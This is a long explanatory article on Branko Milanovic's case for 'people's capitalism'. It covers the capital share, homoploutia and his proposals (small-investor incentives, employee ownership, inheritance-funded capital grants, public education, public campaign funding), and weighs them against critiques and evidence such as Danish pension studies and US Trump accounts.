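# Branko Milanovic's proposals for spreading capital ownership

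## Why a rising capital share widens income gaps

Branko Milanovic is an economist at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York and a former lead economist in the World Bank's research department. In *Capitalism, Alone* (2019) he argues that rich capitalist countries should limit inequality by spreading capital ownership and good education more widely, and rely less on redistributing income afterwards.

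Milanovic calls his goal people's capitalism, a market economy in which people share both capital income (income from owning assets, such as dividends, interest, rent and profits) and labour income (income from work) much more evenly than they do now. His proposals include tax incentives for small investors, better public schooling, employee stock ownership plans (ESOPs), through which workers acquire shares in the company that employs them, and capital grants to every citizen or young adult, funded by inheritance tax. These proposals respond to his worry about the capital share, the part of national income that goes to the owners of capital, which has risen in most rich countries since the late twentieth century. He thinks a further rise will widen income gaps between people if ownership stays as it is, but that changing who owns capital could prevent this.

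### Three kinds of capitalism

Milanovic calls the present system of the United States and similar countries liberal meritocratic capitalism. The law opens careers to everyone, but parents pass on to their children many of the advantages that help in those careers. In *Capitalism(s), Alone*, an excerpt from his book, Milanovic compares this system with two earlier ones. In classical capitalism, for which his model is Britain before 1914, capitalists lived off property and workers lived off wages, with little overlap between the two groups. Social-democratic capitalism prevailed in Western Europe and North America from the end of the Second World War to the early 1980s.

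The capital share rose under classical capitalism, did not rise in the social-democratic decades, and is rising again now. Under all three systems, people who drew a large part of their income from capital were rich. Under the present system, unlike the earlier two, people with high capital incomes also tend to have high salaries. They are managers, physicians, investment bankers and other professionals who also own large financial assets.

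Milanovic admits that his prototype, the United States, fits the label imperfectly. The "liberal" part refers to inheritance taxes and widely available public education, both of which have weakened there over the past thirty years. The capital share also does not always rise. He cites Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014), where the British share moved between 20 and 40 percent of national income from 1770 to 2010, and the French share ranged from more than 45 percent in the 1860s to less than 15 percent in the 1940s.

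### The three conditions

Piketty's book made famous the formula r > g, which means that the return on capital (r) exceeds the growth rate of the economy (g). When this holds and owners reinvest what they earn, capital grows faster than income. In a column on the economics site VoxEU, Milanovic argues that this increases inequality between persons only if three conditions hold.

For the capital share to rise as capital grows relative to income, the return on capital must not fall enough to offset that growth. The capital share equals the return multiplied by the ratio of capital to annual income. If capital is worth four years of national income and returns 5 percent, its owners receive 20 percent of national income. If capital grows to five years of income, they receive 25 percent at the same return, but still 20 percent if the return drops to 4 percent. Milanovic believes recent data easily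 satisfy this condition.

In *Increasing Capital Income Share and Its Effect on Personal Income Inequality*, his chapter in the 2017 collection *After Piketty*, Milanovic instead requires that owners reinvest most of their capital income. The economist Debraj Ray had pointed out that capital would not outgrow income if capitalists consumed all their returns. Milanovic accepts this but answers that people who behaved like that would hardly be capitalists. The two requirements are compatible, since reinvestment determines how fast capital grows and the return determines how much income it yields.

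The next condition is that capital income is more concentrated than labour income. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 100 (one person has everything). Milanovic puts the Gini for capital income in rich countries at 85 to 95, almost twice the figure for labour income. In *Capitalization of the World*, Milanovic and Ranaldi (2026) found Ginis for capital income above 90 in every country they studied. They also found that around 2020 more than half of Americans lived in households with capital income, including private pensions, below $100 per person a year.

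When *Capitalism, Alone* came out, Milanovic told Gilman and Feygin, in *A Vision For Egalitarian Capitalism*, that the richest tenth owned more than 70 percent of US financial assets. More recent figures are no more equal:

- In the St. Louis Fed's *Share of Financial Assets Held by the Top 1%* (2026), the wealthiest 1 percent of households held 36.5 percent of household financial assets in the second quarter of 2026, up from 35.1 percent a year earlier.
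- In the St. Louis Fed's *Share of Financial Assets Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026), the poorer half held 2.2 percent, down from 2.4 percent.
- The top tenth own 88 percent of the stocks that households hold outside retirement accounts, according to Liverance (2026), in *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead*.
- Even the very rich are pulling apart. Osmonbekov (2026), in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, reports that the wealth of the top 0.1 percent has more than doubled since 2019, against growth of 68 percent for the rest of the top 1 percent.

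Income inequality does not always follow these figures. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) reports that, after inflation, median family income rose 7 percent between the two surveys, while the mean fell 6 percent because incomes fell at the top. Fed staff conclude that income inequality decreased slightly.

For a rising capital share to widen income gaps, capital income must be concentrated, and it must go to people who are already rich. Milanovic explains the second condition by contrasting capital income with unemployment benefits. Benefits have a Gini of about 90, much like capital income, because most people receive none in a given year. But the recipients are mostly poor, so inequality falls when benefits make up a larger part of total income. Capital income goes mostly to the rich, so inequality rises when its share grows. In US survey data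 for 2013, it made up 15 percent of the income of the top tenth and a negligible part of the income of the lowest tenths.

### An example with two people

A hypothetical economy of two people has a total labour income of 77 and capital income of 33. If capital income doubles to 66 and labour income stays the same, the capital share rises from 30 to 46 percent. The effect on inequality depends on who owns the capital.

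| Who owns the capital | Rich person (labour + capital) | Poor person (labour + capital) | Income ratio before | Income ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The rich person owns all of it | 67 + 33 | 10 + 0 | 10 | 13.3 |
| (b) Each draws 30 percent of income from it | 70 + 30 | 7 + 3 | 10 | 10 |
| (c) Each owns half | 70 + 16.5 | 7 + 16.5 | 3.7 | 2.6 |

The incomes in case (b) are Milanovic's own example. Cases (a) and (c) are this reference's illustrations of his argument.

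In case (b) the rich person still owns ten times as much capital as the poor one. So the capital share can rise without raising relative inequality even where ownership is far from equal, as long as capital makes up the same proportion of everyone's income. The gap in money widens from 90 to 117, but the Gini and similar measures don't change because they are relative. In case (c) the money gap stays at 63 while both people get richer. Much of the difference between (a) and (c) exists before capital income doubles, since dividing the capital equally gives an income ratio of 3.7 from the start.

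### The model societies in "After Piketty"

Milanovic's 2017 chapter turns this reasoning into a formula. With only two kinds of income, the Gini of total income is

$$G = s_l R_l G_l + s_c R_c G_c$$

where $s_l$ and $s_c$ are the shares of labour and capital in total income, and $G_l$ and $G_c$ are the Ginis of each. $R_c$ measures how closely a ranking of people by capital income matches a ranking by total income. It equals 1 if the two rankings are identical and is near 0 if they are unrelated; the corresponding figure for unemployment benefits is negative. When the capital share goes up by one percentage point, the overall Gini changes by $R_c G_c - R_l G_l$ points, with the Ginis on the right written from 0 to 1.

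He then applies the formula to three simplified societies. In the socialist one, everybody receives the same capital income, either because the state owns all capital and pays out the returns or because each person owns an equal amount. So $G_c$ is zero, and a higher capital share leaves inequality unchanged or lowers it, as in case (c).

In classical capitalism, workers have no capital income, capitalists have no labour income, and every capitalist is richer than every worker. In this system, a rising capital share increases income inequality. The link gets stronger as the share grows, though at a diminishing rate.

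In Milanovic's "new capitalism", everyone receives income from both capital and labour. If capital provides the same proportion of everyone's income, a higher capital share has no effect on inequality. If that proportion rises with income, inequality increases by the difference between the Ginis for capital and labour income. Milanovic places today's rich countries close to the second case and wants them to move towards the first.

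To estimate the effect in real economies, Milanovic calculated $R_c$ from 138 household surveys covering seventeen rich countries between the late 1960s and 2013. The average was 0.46. In the United States it rose from 0.54 in the late 1970s to 0.64 in 2013, and in Sweden from about 0.2 in the mid-1970s to 0.5 by 2000. Using the post-2000 average of 0.51, he gets 0.51 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.5, or about 0.16. A five-point rise in the capital share, roughly what the United States saw between 1975 and 2012, would therefore add only about 0.8 of a point to the Gini.

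That is small compared with the US Gini for market income, which was 53 in the 2000 survey. It may be an underestimate, because surveys miss much of the capital income at the top. $R_c$ is 0.78 in US tax records for 2004 but 0.64 in the survey. Other research that Milanovic cites has mixed results. Erik Bengtsson and Daniel Waldenström found a fairly strong long-run association between the capital share and the income share of the top 1 percent in fifteen countries. Maura Francese and Carlos Mulas-Granados found that the capital share had a negligible effect, and that growing wage inequality accounted for most of the rise in income inequality since the 1970s.

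### Homoploutia

The formula treats labour and capital income separately, but the same people can be among the highest earners from both. Milanovic calls this homoploutia, from the Greek words for "same" and "wealth". In the book's example, a poor group has 4 units of labour income and 1 of capital income, while a rich group has 4 and 16, giving it four times the poor group's total income. If the rich group's labour income rises to 8 units, its total becomes 4.8 times the poor group's.

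To measure homoploutia, Berman and Milanovic (2021), in *Homoploutia*, rank the US population twice, by capital income and by labour income, and count how many of the top tenth on one list are in the top tenth on the other. If the two incomes were unrelated, the answer would be 10 percent. They use three sources:

- the main US household income survey, as standardised by the Luxembourg Income Study, from 1974;
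- an extended version of the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, which goes back to 1950;
- the Distributional National Accounts, which combine tax records, surveys and national accounts, from 1962.

The overlap was about 10 percent in 1950 and about 25 percent in the early 1960s. It fell to 17 percent by 1985, then rose to about 30 percent by 2018. Milanovic (2025) summarises this as a rise from a fifth of the top US decile in the 1980s to almost a third now. Everyone in the overlap is also in the top tenth by total income, so the percentage is the same for that group. The three sources agree closely after the mid-1980s.

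Berman and Milanovic also estimate how much homoploutia, the overlap between top capital earners and top labour earners, has added to inequality. The top tenth's share of US income rose from 37 percent in 1986 to 47 percent in 2020. They calculate that if the overlap had stayed at its 1986 level while the distributions of capital and labour income changed as they actually did, the rise would have been about 2 percentage points smaller. They therefore estimate that homoploutia explains about 20 percent of the increase. Milanovic later dated the estimate from 1980, but the working paper and the journal version, *Homoploutia* (Berman and Milanovic 2023), both start in 1986.

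In the same exercise, the rising capital share accounts for less than half a percentage point of the ten-point increase. About three-quarters of the increase came from growing inequality within labour income and within capital income. The rising capital share by itself therefore explains little of the increase in the United States so far. Milanovic's warning about it is more relevant to the future, when he expects automation to push the share up further.

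Milanovic also sees a political problem. A homoploutic elite can rely on its salaries when the stock market falls and on its assets when the job market is weak. Its members have also studied and worked hard, so they are likely to feel that they deserve all of their income, including the part that comes from capital.

Milanovic reports overlaps of almost 30 percent in the United States and Italy, 16 percent in Japan and South Korea, 9 percent in Hungary, and 8 percent in Brazil and Mexico. China has the highest figure, 32 percent, based on data for 2013. The low figures for Brazil and Mexico need careful interpretation because Milanovic and Ranaldi find that more than 95 percent of people there have little or no capital income. The top tenth by capital income in those countries must therefore include many people who own almost no capital.

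The measure has other limits. The surveys count households, so a couple in which one partner has the salary and the other the shares can qualify as homoploutic. Tax data can also record an owner's pay for running a business as profit, which blurs the line between labor and capital income. When Berman and Milanovic left out the top 1 percent, where this second problem is worst, the trend hardly changed.

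They could not establish how people reached the top of both the labour-income and capital-income lists. Some may have saved from high salaries until their investments paid well. Others may have inherited capital and then taken well-paid jobs, perhaps after an expensive education. Since 1985 the overlap has moved almost exactly in line with inequality in labour income, but this is consistent with either explanation. To distinguish between them, researchers would have to follow the same people for many years and know what they saved and inherited. Milanovic wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet done so. The answer matters for his proposals because an inheritance tax can reduce an inherited fortune before the heir receives it, but applies to a fortune saved from salaries only when its owner dies.

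## What Milanovic proposes, and why he prefers it to more redistribution

Rich countries reduced income and wealth inequality between the end of the Second World War and the early 1980s. Milanovic (2018) attributes this to strong trade unions, mass education, high taxes and large government transfers, and argues that none of these can do the same in this century.

### Why he thinks the older tools have run out

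Union membership has declined in every rich country, especially in the private sector. Milanovic accepts that hostile governments contributed, but thinks the main cause is a change in how people work. A union can organise one large factory more easily than a workforce scattered across small offices, shops and homes. Workers also lost bargaining power after the Cold War, when China rejoined the world economy and many more people began to work for wages under capitalism. He expects this effect to last for decades.

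Average schooling in the West rose from between four and six years in the 1950s to thirteen or more today, which narrowed the pay gap between graduates and everyone else. In the mid-1970s the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen believed the gap would close entirely by the end of the century. But no country can triple its years of schooling again, which limits how much further education can narrow the gap.

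Milanovic sees the limit on taxes and transfers as mostly political. He thinks middle-class voters understand that pensions and schools need taxes, but doubt that they would gain much by paying more. In the book, he also cites the threat of capital flight, according to Dublin Review of Books' *The C Word* (2021). Martin's *Liberal Meritocratic Capitalism*, a summary of the book's second chapter, explains his argument that a welfare state needs nearly everyone to take part. As incomes polarise, the rich buy private health care, schooling and pensions, and the public versions lose their support.

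Milanovic said in his interview with Gilman and Feygin that richer people and the affluent middle class already face tax rates of 45 to 55 percent "on average", and that people would not vote for 70 percent. He didn't specify a country, or whether he meant the share of their total income paid in tax or the rate on their last dollar. The difference can be large. If a country taxes income at 25 percent up to $100,000 and at 50 percent above that, someone who earns $150,000 pays 50 percent on their last dollar but only a third of their total income.

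The claim is also weaker for the very rich. In an earlier version of the Gilman and Feygin interview, Milanovic applied the figures to "the affluent middle class". Oxford Political Review's *Rethinking Inequality* (2026) recounts that over a million New Yorkers have since elected Zohran Mamdani mayor on a platform of higher taxes on wealthy households and corporations. But that is one city, and most of those voters expected richer people to pay. Historical evidence supports Milanovic more. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* that countries sharply raise taxes on the wealthy only when they fight a particular kind of war.

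### The case for taxes, transfers and unions

The journalist Robert Kuttner defended social democracy in his 2020 review of *Capitalism, Alone* for The New York Review of Books. Milanovic writes in the book that today's "hypercommercialized capitalism" has no viable alternative. Kuttner answers that social democracy was a viable alternative for nearly half a century, and that it combined record growth with falling inequality. He thinks it became politically unviable only because capitalists regained power that activist governments and organised workers had taken from them.

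Kuttner also thinks governments can limit capital flight. From about 1944 to 1973, the Bretton Woods rules shielded countries from speculative capital flows, which left governments room to regulate business and protect workers. He supports the economist Dani Rodrik's proposal to return to that shallower kind of globalisation.

Milanovic and Kuttner both believe that labour has lost power to capital, but they disagree about whether a government could reverse this. Kuttner thinks it could, because he blames political defeats that later victories could overturn. Milanovic attributes the loss to dispersed workplaces and a worldwide surplus of labour, which no single country can undo. Kuttner's history shows that the old tools worked, but not how to unionise a workforce spread over thousands of small employers. Milanovic's structural causes can't be the whole explanation, because Scandinavia still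 has strong unions despite facing the same technology and Chinese competition.

Milanovic provides some of the best evidence for transfers. In *Why Economists Should Care About Inequality, with Branko Milanovic* (2025), an episode of the podcast Capitalisn't, he said that inequality of market income in the United States rose by about 1.5 Gini points during the Covid pandemic. Inequality after taxes and transfers fell by about 1.5 points, because the government paid out very large sums, mostly to people below the top 30 percent. That three-point difference is nearly four times the increase in inequality he calculated for a five-point rise in the capital share. Transfers therefore still reduce inequality when a government funds them. He doubts that a government could spend this much every year, since he put the cost at 15 to 18 percent of GDP.

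The Nordic countries are another difficulty for him. Ranaldi and Milanovic (2022) studied how the mix of capital and labour income differed between rich and poor in 47 countries between 1995 and 2018. Where the mix differs more, income inequality is usually higher. The Nordic countries are exceptions because the mix differs greatly but inequality is low, though they are less exceptional once the researchers account for largely compulsory pensions. In a later post for the Stone Center (2025), Milanovic pointed out that no country in the data combines high inequality with a similar mix for rich and poor. This is encouraging for his proposals, but the Nordic countries reached low inequality without spreading capital income evenly.

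### People's capitalism

In a *Foreign Affairs* essay excerpted by the Stone Center (2019), Milanovic presents people's capitalism as a more advanced stage of liberal capitalism. Under this system, meaningful ownership of capital would extend far beyond the top tenth, and access to the best schools and jobs would not depend on family background.

Social democracy also aims to limit inequality, but it relies on taxing and transferring incomes after people have earned them. Under people's capitalism, incomes would be more equal before tax, so Milanovic thinks modest redistribution, such as food stamps and housing benefits, would be enough. American Affairs' *Nonliberal Capitalism* describes him as wanting to eliminate the welfare state, which goes further than his own wording.

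Milanovic explains in his 2018 essay that if the rich have twice as much capital and twice as much skill as the poor, and everyone earns the same return on each unit, the rich can't have more than twice the income. But according to Martin, the book reports that the rich earn higher returns on their assets because they own more shares and less housing, pay less tax on the proceeds and face lower fees. If they owned twice as much capital but earned 6 percent on it while the poor earned 4, their capital income would be three times as high.

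The name echoes the "popular capitalism" that Margaret Thatcher called for in 1986. Milanovic thinks nothing has come of that call. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on his column, likens him to the "petty-bourgeois socialists" Marx criticised, who hoped to tame capitalism by distributing property widely. It adds that the idea might well work.

### Shares for small investors and employees

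Milanovic's ownership measures target two of his three conditions. They aim to make capital income less concentrated and to send less of it to people who are already rich. They do not try to change the other condition, the return on capital.

Milanovic wants tax preferences that make shares more attractive to small and medium investors and less attractive to big ones. He thinks US policy does the opposite. He also suggests that the state insure shares up to a certain amount, with a guaranteed real return of perhaps 1 percent a year even if the market falls. Suppose a household has $10,000 in insured shares and inflation is 2 percent. After a year the guaranteed value is about $10,300. If the shares have dropped to $8,000, the state owes about $2,300, and if they have risen to $11,000, it owes nothing. These figures are illustrative, since Milanovic does not set a limit or explain when savers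 could claim.

Taxpayers would bear the cost through lost revenue and claims, which would arrive together because a crash hits every saver at once. Large shareholders would pay too if their taxes rose. Middle-class households are the most likely to benefit. In 2013 the middle 60 percent of Americans had about two-thirds of their wealth in housing and 16 percent in pension funds, according to Martin, so they have room to hold more shares. A tax break does little for a household with nothing to invest. Democratic Audit's *Book Review* (2019) compares the idea to the share savings account Norway introduced in 2017 and notes that Milanovic does not analyse in detail whether such measures would be enough.

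Employee stock ownership plans (ESOPs) let wage earners acquire shares in the company they work for. Workers might get the shares at a preferential price, with tax advantages like those the rich now enjoy. The state pays for the tax relief, and existing shareholders bear part of the cost if workers buy below the market price. Milanovic would let workers sell their shares when they leave the company, but he hopes that having owned shares will make them more willing to keep investing. ESOPs would give more capital income to people who live mainly from wages, though not to those who work for the government or have no job.

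He also wants workers to help manage their companies. When Gilman and Feygin asked about a British Labour Party plan to move up to 10 percent of larger companies' equity into employee trusts, he called it very similar to his own proposal. He added that, according to various studies, greater worker participation should be very good for productivity, so more equality need not mean less growth. One difference is that a trust holds shares for the workforce as a group, whereas in his column individual workers sell their own.

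### Inheritance tax and capital grants

Milanovic takes the idea of capital grants from the British economist Anthony Atkinson, who advocated them in *Inequality: What Can Be Done?* (2015). He also names James Meade, an earlier British economist who discussed many of these tools at length in the 1970s and 1980s. A tax on large inheritances would pay for the grants. Capital income would become less concentrated because the tax would reduce the biggest fortunes and the grants would reach people who could never have saved the money.

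Milanovic's texts differ on who would get the money. In the 2018 essay, he proposes a grant for every young adult and would also accept a wealth tax as the source, while in the interview with Gilman and Feygin the grants go to all citizens. The choice greatly affects the size of each grant. In a country of 50 million people where a million turn 18 and estates worth $100 billion change hands each year, a tax that collects a fifth of the estates' value could give each new adult $20,000, enough to noticeably change what they own, or each citizen only $400.

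A higher inheritance tax would still redistribute, although it would fall on wealth, usually once a generation. Milanovic's argument about sceptical voters concerns taxes on current income, and he offers no evidence that they would prefer to tax inheritances more.

### Schools and universities

People with the same number of years of education often earn very different wages, depending on where they studied. Milanovic considers this a significant source of wage inequality, whether employers are responding to real differences between schools or only to perceived ones. He therefore wants governments to invest heavily in public schools and universities, and to end the tax-free status and other advantages of private universities with large endowments.

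Milanovic told Gilman and Feygin that, by a recent calculation, preparing a child to compete for admission to a top private university costs more than $1 million. He argued in his interview with ProMarket that the rich use the high cost of private education to reduce the competition their children face.

Gülser (2025), in *Branko Milanović. Capitalism, Alone*, doubts that better public education would change wages much. Managers often hire through school and professional networks, so a good education at a less prestigious university may not get a graduate into the best-paid jobs. The objection is strongest where universities differ in reputation but not in the quality of their education, because extra spending on teaching doesn't improve a university's reputation quickly.

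Equal schooling would reduce inequality in labour income, and so in total income, but it would not alter the conditions on capital income. Under the formula in Milanovic's 2017 chapter, it would also make inequality more sensitive to the capital share, which is a reason to spread capital as well as skills. If the Gini for labour income fell from 50 to 40 and the other terms stayed the same, each extra point of capital share would add about 0.22 of a point to the overall Gini, up from 0.16.

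### Public money for election campaigns

Wealthy people who dislike these measures could pay for campaigns against them. Goldhammer, in *A Tale of Two Capitalisms*, quotes Milanovic's view that the rich get their influence "through the funding of political parties and electoral campaigns". The book reports that the top 1 percent of the top 1 percent gave 40 percent of US campaign donations in 2016. Finance & Development's *End of History?* (2020) describes the book's remedy as strictly limited and exclusively public funding of campaigns. Donors would then lose a means of blocking or repealing the other reforms.

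Politicians who won under the present rules would have to pass this reform. The Nation's *Can Capitalism Be Fixed?* asks how any of Milanovic's policies could get through if the rich dominate politics as much as he believes, and why a wealth tax would not cause capital flight. Gülser and Kuttner raise similar doubts. This is a serious problem for his argument, because he rejects higher income taxes largely on political grounds. Raising taxes on inheritance and on large shareholders would mean winning over the same voters and contending with the same donors as raising income taxes. Tax breaks for small savers are easier to pass, and as The Nation remarks, encouraging the middle class to own assets has long been policy.

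Milanovic told ProMarket that nothing would happen without a groundswell of popular support. By 2025 he was less hopeful, saying on Capitalisn't that fifteen years of debate about inequality had changed little in policy.

### How his lists differ

Milanovic's proposals have varied. Martin and The Nation report that the book's proposals include employee shareholding, which is missing from the *Foreign Affairs* essay and the ProMarket interview.

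| Text | Help for small investors | Employee shares | Inheritance tax | Better public education | Public campaign funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxEU column (2017) | Yes, with insurance | Yes | Yes, for grants | No | No |
| Essay (2018) | Yes, with a guaranteed return | Yes | Yes, or a wealth tax, for grants | Yes | No |
| *Capitalism, Alone* (2019) | Yes | Yes | Yes, or a wealth tax | Yes | Yes |
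| Interview with Gilman and Feygin | Yes, with insurance | Yes | Yes, for grants | Yes | No |
| *Foreign Affairs* essay (2019) | Yes | No | Yes, on the very rich | Yes | Yes |
| ProMarket interview | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, as campaign finance reform |

He gives no reason for leaving out employee shares, and probably just shortened the list, since the book and the interview with Gilman and Feygin include them. But the two texts without employee shares don't mention capital grants either. Their proposals would tax large inheritances and encourage the middle class to invest, but would give no capital to households without savings.

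## Whether these measures would spread ownership and keep it spread

Milanovic does not show that his measures would be large enough, as Roberto Iacono pointed out in his review for Democratic Audit. The formula in Milanovic's 2017 chapter gives a rough idea of the size needed. With his averages for rich countries since 2000, a rising capital share would stop adding to inequality if the Gini for capital income fell from 90 to about 59. One way to get there would be to pay out a third of all capital income to everyone in equal amounts and leave the rest as it is. Milanovic does not make this calculation, and it probably overstates the change needed, because wider ownership would also weaken the link between having capital income and being rich. But even half that payout would be far larger than the programmes economists have studied.

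### Tax incentives for saving

Some of the best evidence comes from Denmark, where researchers can follow the savings of the whole population. In 1999 the government cut the tax subsidy on one kind of pension account for people in the top tax bracket. Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2012), in *Active vs. Passive Decisions and Crowdout in Retirement Savings Accounts*, found that 85 percent of people are "passive savers" who do not respond to subsidies. The active savers tend to be wealthier and to know more about finance, and they respond largely by moving money from one account to another. In another version of the paper, they estimate that each $1 the government spends on subsidies raises total saving by 1 cent.

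Automatic contributions worked much better. Chetty and Friedman (2013) report that when workers moved to an employer that paid an extra $1,000 a year into their pension, their total saving rose by more than $850, although most could have cancelled out the increase by saving less elsewhere. The effect lasted for ten years after the move. The researchers also studied a rule that made all Danes put 1 percent of their earnings into a retirement account from 1998 to 2003. People hardly reduced their other saving in response, and total saving fell again when the rule ended.

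This evidence weakens the case for tax preferences, Milanovic's main offer to small investors, but it isn't conclusive. The 1999 reform affected high earners and concerned pensions rather than shares. Milanovic's aim also doesn't require people to save more, since a family that moves $5,000 from a bank deposit into shares can expect more capital income. Still, people who ignore one tax incentive will probably ignore another, and those who respond are likely to own capital already. A low ceiling on the tax break would at least limit how much existing owners gain.

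The Danish results favour automatic contributions, which are not on any of Milanovic's lists. EBRI, a US institute that studies workplace benefits, objects that the research did not consider how employers would react. American employers offer workplace pensions voluntarily and often pay into them, and some might stop if the rules changed. The sums are also modest, since six years of contributions at 1 percent would give a worker on $40,000 a year $2,400 plus returns.

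Norway's share savings account comes closer to what Milanovic has in mind. People can buy and sell investments inside the account without paying tax on the gains (Næss and Platou 2026, *Stock savings account proposed to cover Euronext Growth*). The Norwegian government describes it as a way to give ordinary savers the same kind of tax treatment as people who invest through their own company. At the end of 2024 there were 2,177,467 accounts in a country of about 5.6 million people.

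That is a lot of accounts, but one person can have several, and the total does not show how many holders had never owned shares before. In Finland, which introduced a similar account in 2020, most early users had already owned shares. The benefit also grows with wealth. Suppose a saver earns 8 percent in a year, sells, reinvests, and would normally owe 30 percent tax on the gain. With $2,000 in shares, the account postpones $48 of tax, which earns the saver about $4 over the next year. With $200,000, it postpones $4,800, which earns about $380.

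### Capital grants

A grant reaches people who have nothing to invest, but they may not put it into shares. Briggs, Cesarini and colleagues studied three Swedish lotteries, where chance decides who gets the money (*Financial Windfalls, Portfolio Allocations, and Risk Preferences*, 2023). Winning $100,000 lowered the proportion of a household's portfolio in risky assets, such as shares, by 5 percentage points.

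The household can still end up with more shares. If it has $50,000 and keeps 40 percent of it in shares, it owns $20,000 worth. If it then wins $100,000, saves all of it and lowers the proportion to 35 percent, it owns $52,500 worth. Milanovic's grants would probably be much smaller than these prizes, so the percentages may not apply to them. But a government that wants grants to spread share ownership has a reason to pay them in shares rather than cash.

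The United States began doing this on a small scale in July 2026. Congress created Trump accounts, which are investment accounts for children, in President Trump's 2025 tax law. The IRS's *4 million children have been signed up for Trump Accounts* and InvestmentNews' *Trump Accounts surpass 6 million signups* (2026) set out the main rules:

- The Treasury pays $1,000 to each child born from 2025 to 2028 who is a US citizen with a valid Social Security number.
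- Any child under 18 can have an account, and family, friends and employers can together add up to $5,000 a year.
- The money goes into funds that track an index of mainly US shares, and almost nobody can withdraw it before the year the child turns 18.
- After that, the ordinary rules for individual retirement accounts apply. Withdrawals before the age of 59½ usually carry a 10 percent penalty, with exceptions for some spending, such as university fees.

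Few parents signed up at first. *Nearly 70 million kids now have a Trump Account* (Tronco, 2026) reports that the Treasury then opened accounts for more than 60 million children automatically, bringing the total to nearly 70 million in October. But a parent still has to claim the account before the child can receive the $1,000. Political Wire's *Millions Aren’t Claiming Their Kids’ Trump Accounts* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal estimate that 1.7 million children, roughly a quarter of those eligible, had received the money about five months after the launch.

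In *Trump Accounts are catching on, but slowly*, Primack (2026) thinks that many parents don't know about the accounts, that Trump's name puts some of them off, and that claiming one takes too many steps. In a September survey reported in EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026), 55 percent of eligible parents had heard of the accounts and 5 percent had opened one. Take-up may improve soon, because parents claimed nearly a million accounts over the Thanksgiving weekend and most big tax-filing services will offer the option next year.

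An older experiment suggests that automatic payment would solve most of this problem. In 2007, researchers at WashU, a university in St. Louis, enrolled a group of newborns in Oklahoma in education savings accounts with $1,000 each, and left the parents of a comparison group to open accounts themselves. WashU reports that nineteen years later, all the children in the first group still have accounts with money in them, compared with about 6 percent in the second. The researchers campaign for such accounts, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The result shows that people keep an asset they receive automatically and can use only for education. It is weaker evidence of what young adults would do with a grant they could spend freely.

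Trump accounts still hold only a tiny share of American households' financial assets. They held over $9 billion at the start of December 2026, according to EconoTimes, which is less than a hundredth of 1 percent of the total. Much of that money probably comes from the computer billionaire Michael Dell and his wife Susan, who pledged $6.25 billion in gifts of $250 per child. Friends and family had contributed about $1 billion (Sinkewicz 2026, *Trump Accounts hit major milestone as family contributions surpass $1 billion*).

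The accounts could widen the gap between children. By June, families earning $200,000 or more had opened 14 percent of them, though they make up only about 5 percent of households with children. InvestmentNews cites a calculation by the broker Charles Schwab that a child who gets the $1,000 and the maximum from their parents every year could have $191,000 at 18, assuming growth of 6 percent a year. At the same rate, the $1,000 alone would grow to about $2,850. Some of that difference would exist without the accounts, because some rich parents would have saved the money for their children anyway, as the Danish evidence on active savers suggests. Milanovic's grants, by contrast, would be larger than the $1,000, would not come with a tax break for rich parents, and would draw on a tax on large inheritances.

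### Employee ownership

Most research on employee ownership looks at whether it helps the company. O'Boyle, Patel and Gonzalez-Mulé (2016), in *Employee Ownership and Firm Performance*, combined 102 samples covering about 57,000 firms and found an average correlation of 0.04 between employee ownership and performance. This is very small, accounting for less than 1 percent of the differences in performance between firms. The analysis doesn't directly test Milanovic's claim about worker participation and productivity, because workers can own shares without having a say in how the company is run. His main purpose is to give workers more capital income, and for that it may be enough that these companies do no worse than others.

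In Social Europe's *What to do about economic inequality?*, the political scientist Bo Rothstein argues that workers benefit from ESOPs, earning higher wages and holding far more assets than workers elsewhere, often as pension capital. He writes that a long-serving cashier at Publix, an American supermarket chain with over 180,000 employees, usually retires as a dollar millionaire. But Publix has been unusually successful, and comparisons between companies cannot easily separate the effect of an ESOP from that of working for a profitable firm.

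A bigger problem is that ESOPs cover few employees. US law has given the plans tax relief since 1974, yet Rothstein reports that just over a tenth of American employees work in the nearly 7,000 companies that have one. Employees hold a majority stake in more than 4,000 of these companies.

Workers also take a risk when their wages and savings depend on the same company. Rothstein says they need not take personal financial risks, because an ESOP can borrow against the company's assets to buy the shares. This borrowing protects the money workers already have, but not the value of the shares they build up. Employees of United Airlines took a 55 percent stake in 1994 in return for lower pay. When the airline filed for bankruptcy in 2002, many lost their jobs, and their shares became nearly worthless.

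A worker who sells some of the shares and buys a broad fund reduces this risk and still owns capital. So letting workers sell when they leave the company, as Milanovic wants, makes sense for them, but it also makes it easier for the shares to end up with someone richer.

### Whether people keep their shares

Margaret Thatcher's governments sold British Telecom, British Gas and other state companies partly by offering cheap shares to the public. The aim was "popular capitalism", which Milanovic considers a failed promise. The number of individual shareholders in Britain rose from about 3 million in 1979 to around 11 million by the early 1990s, but many owned shares in only one or two companies.

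Individuals held 28 percent of British quoted shares by value in 1981 but only 11 percent in 2022, according to the Office for National Statistics. Foreign investors now own more than half of the market, so rich Britons did not simply buy the rest. The figures also leave out the shares that many Britons own through pension funds. The privatisations therefore show that a cheap offer can create millions of shareholders without giving them a large or lasting part of the market. They don't show what would happen if a government repeated the offer for every generation.

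Share ownership can become concentrated among the rich even if nobody cheats and everyone earns the same return. Two households might each receive $10,000 in shares that return 5 percent a year. The richer one lives on its salary and reinvests the return. The poorer one spends the return and also sells 3 percent of its shares each year to pay for repairs or periods without work. After twenty years the richer household has about $26,500 in shares and the poorer one about $5,400, so the poorer one receives only about a fifth as much capital income. It may still have made sensible decisions, and paying off a debt can be better for it than keeping shares.

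Swedish data suggest that inheritances reduce wealth inequality only temporarily. Nekoei and Seim (2023), in *How Do Inheritances Shape Wealth Inequality?*, compared heirs whose parents died at different times, a difference largely due to chance. Inheritances at first reduced the share of wealth held by the richest, because even small sums were large relative to what less wealthy heirs already owned. Within about a decade the effect had reversed, because less wealthy heirs had used up most of their inheritance while the wealthiest still had theirs.

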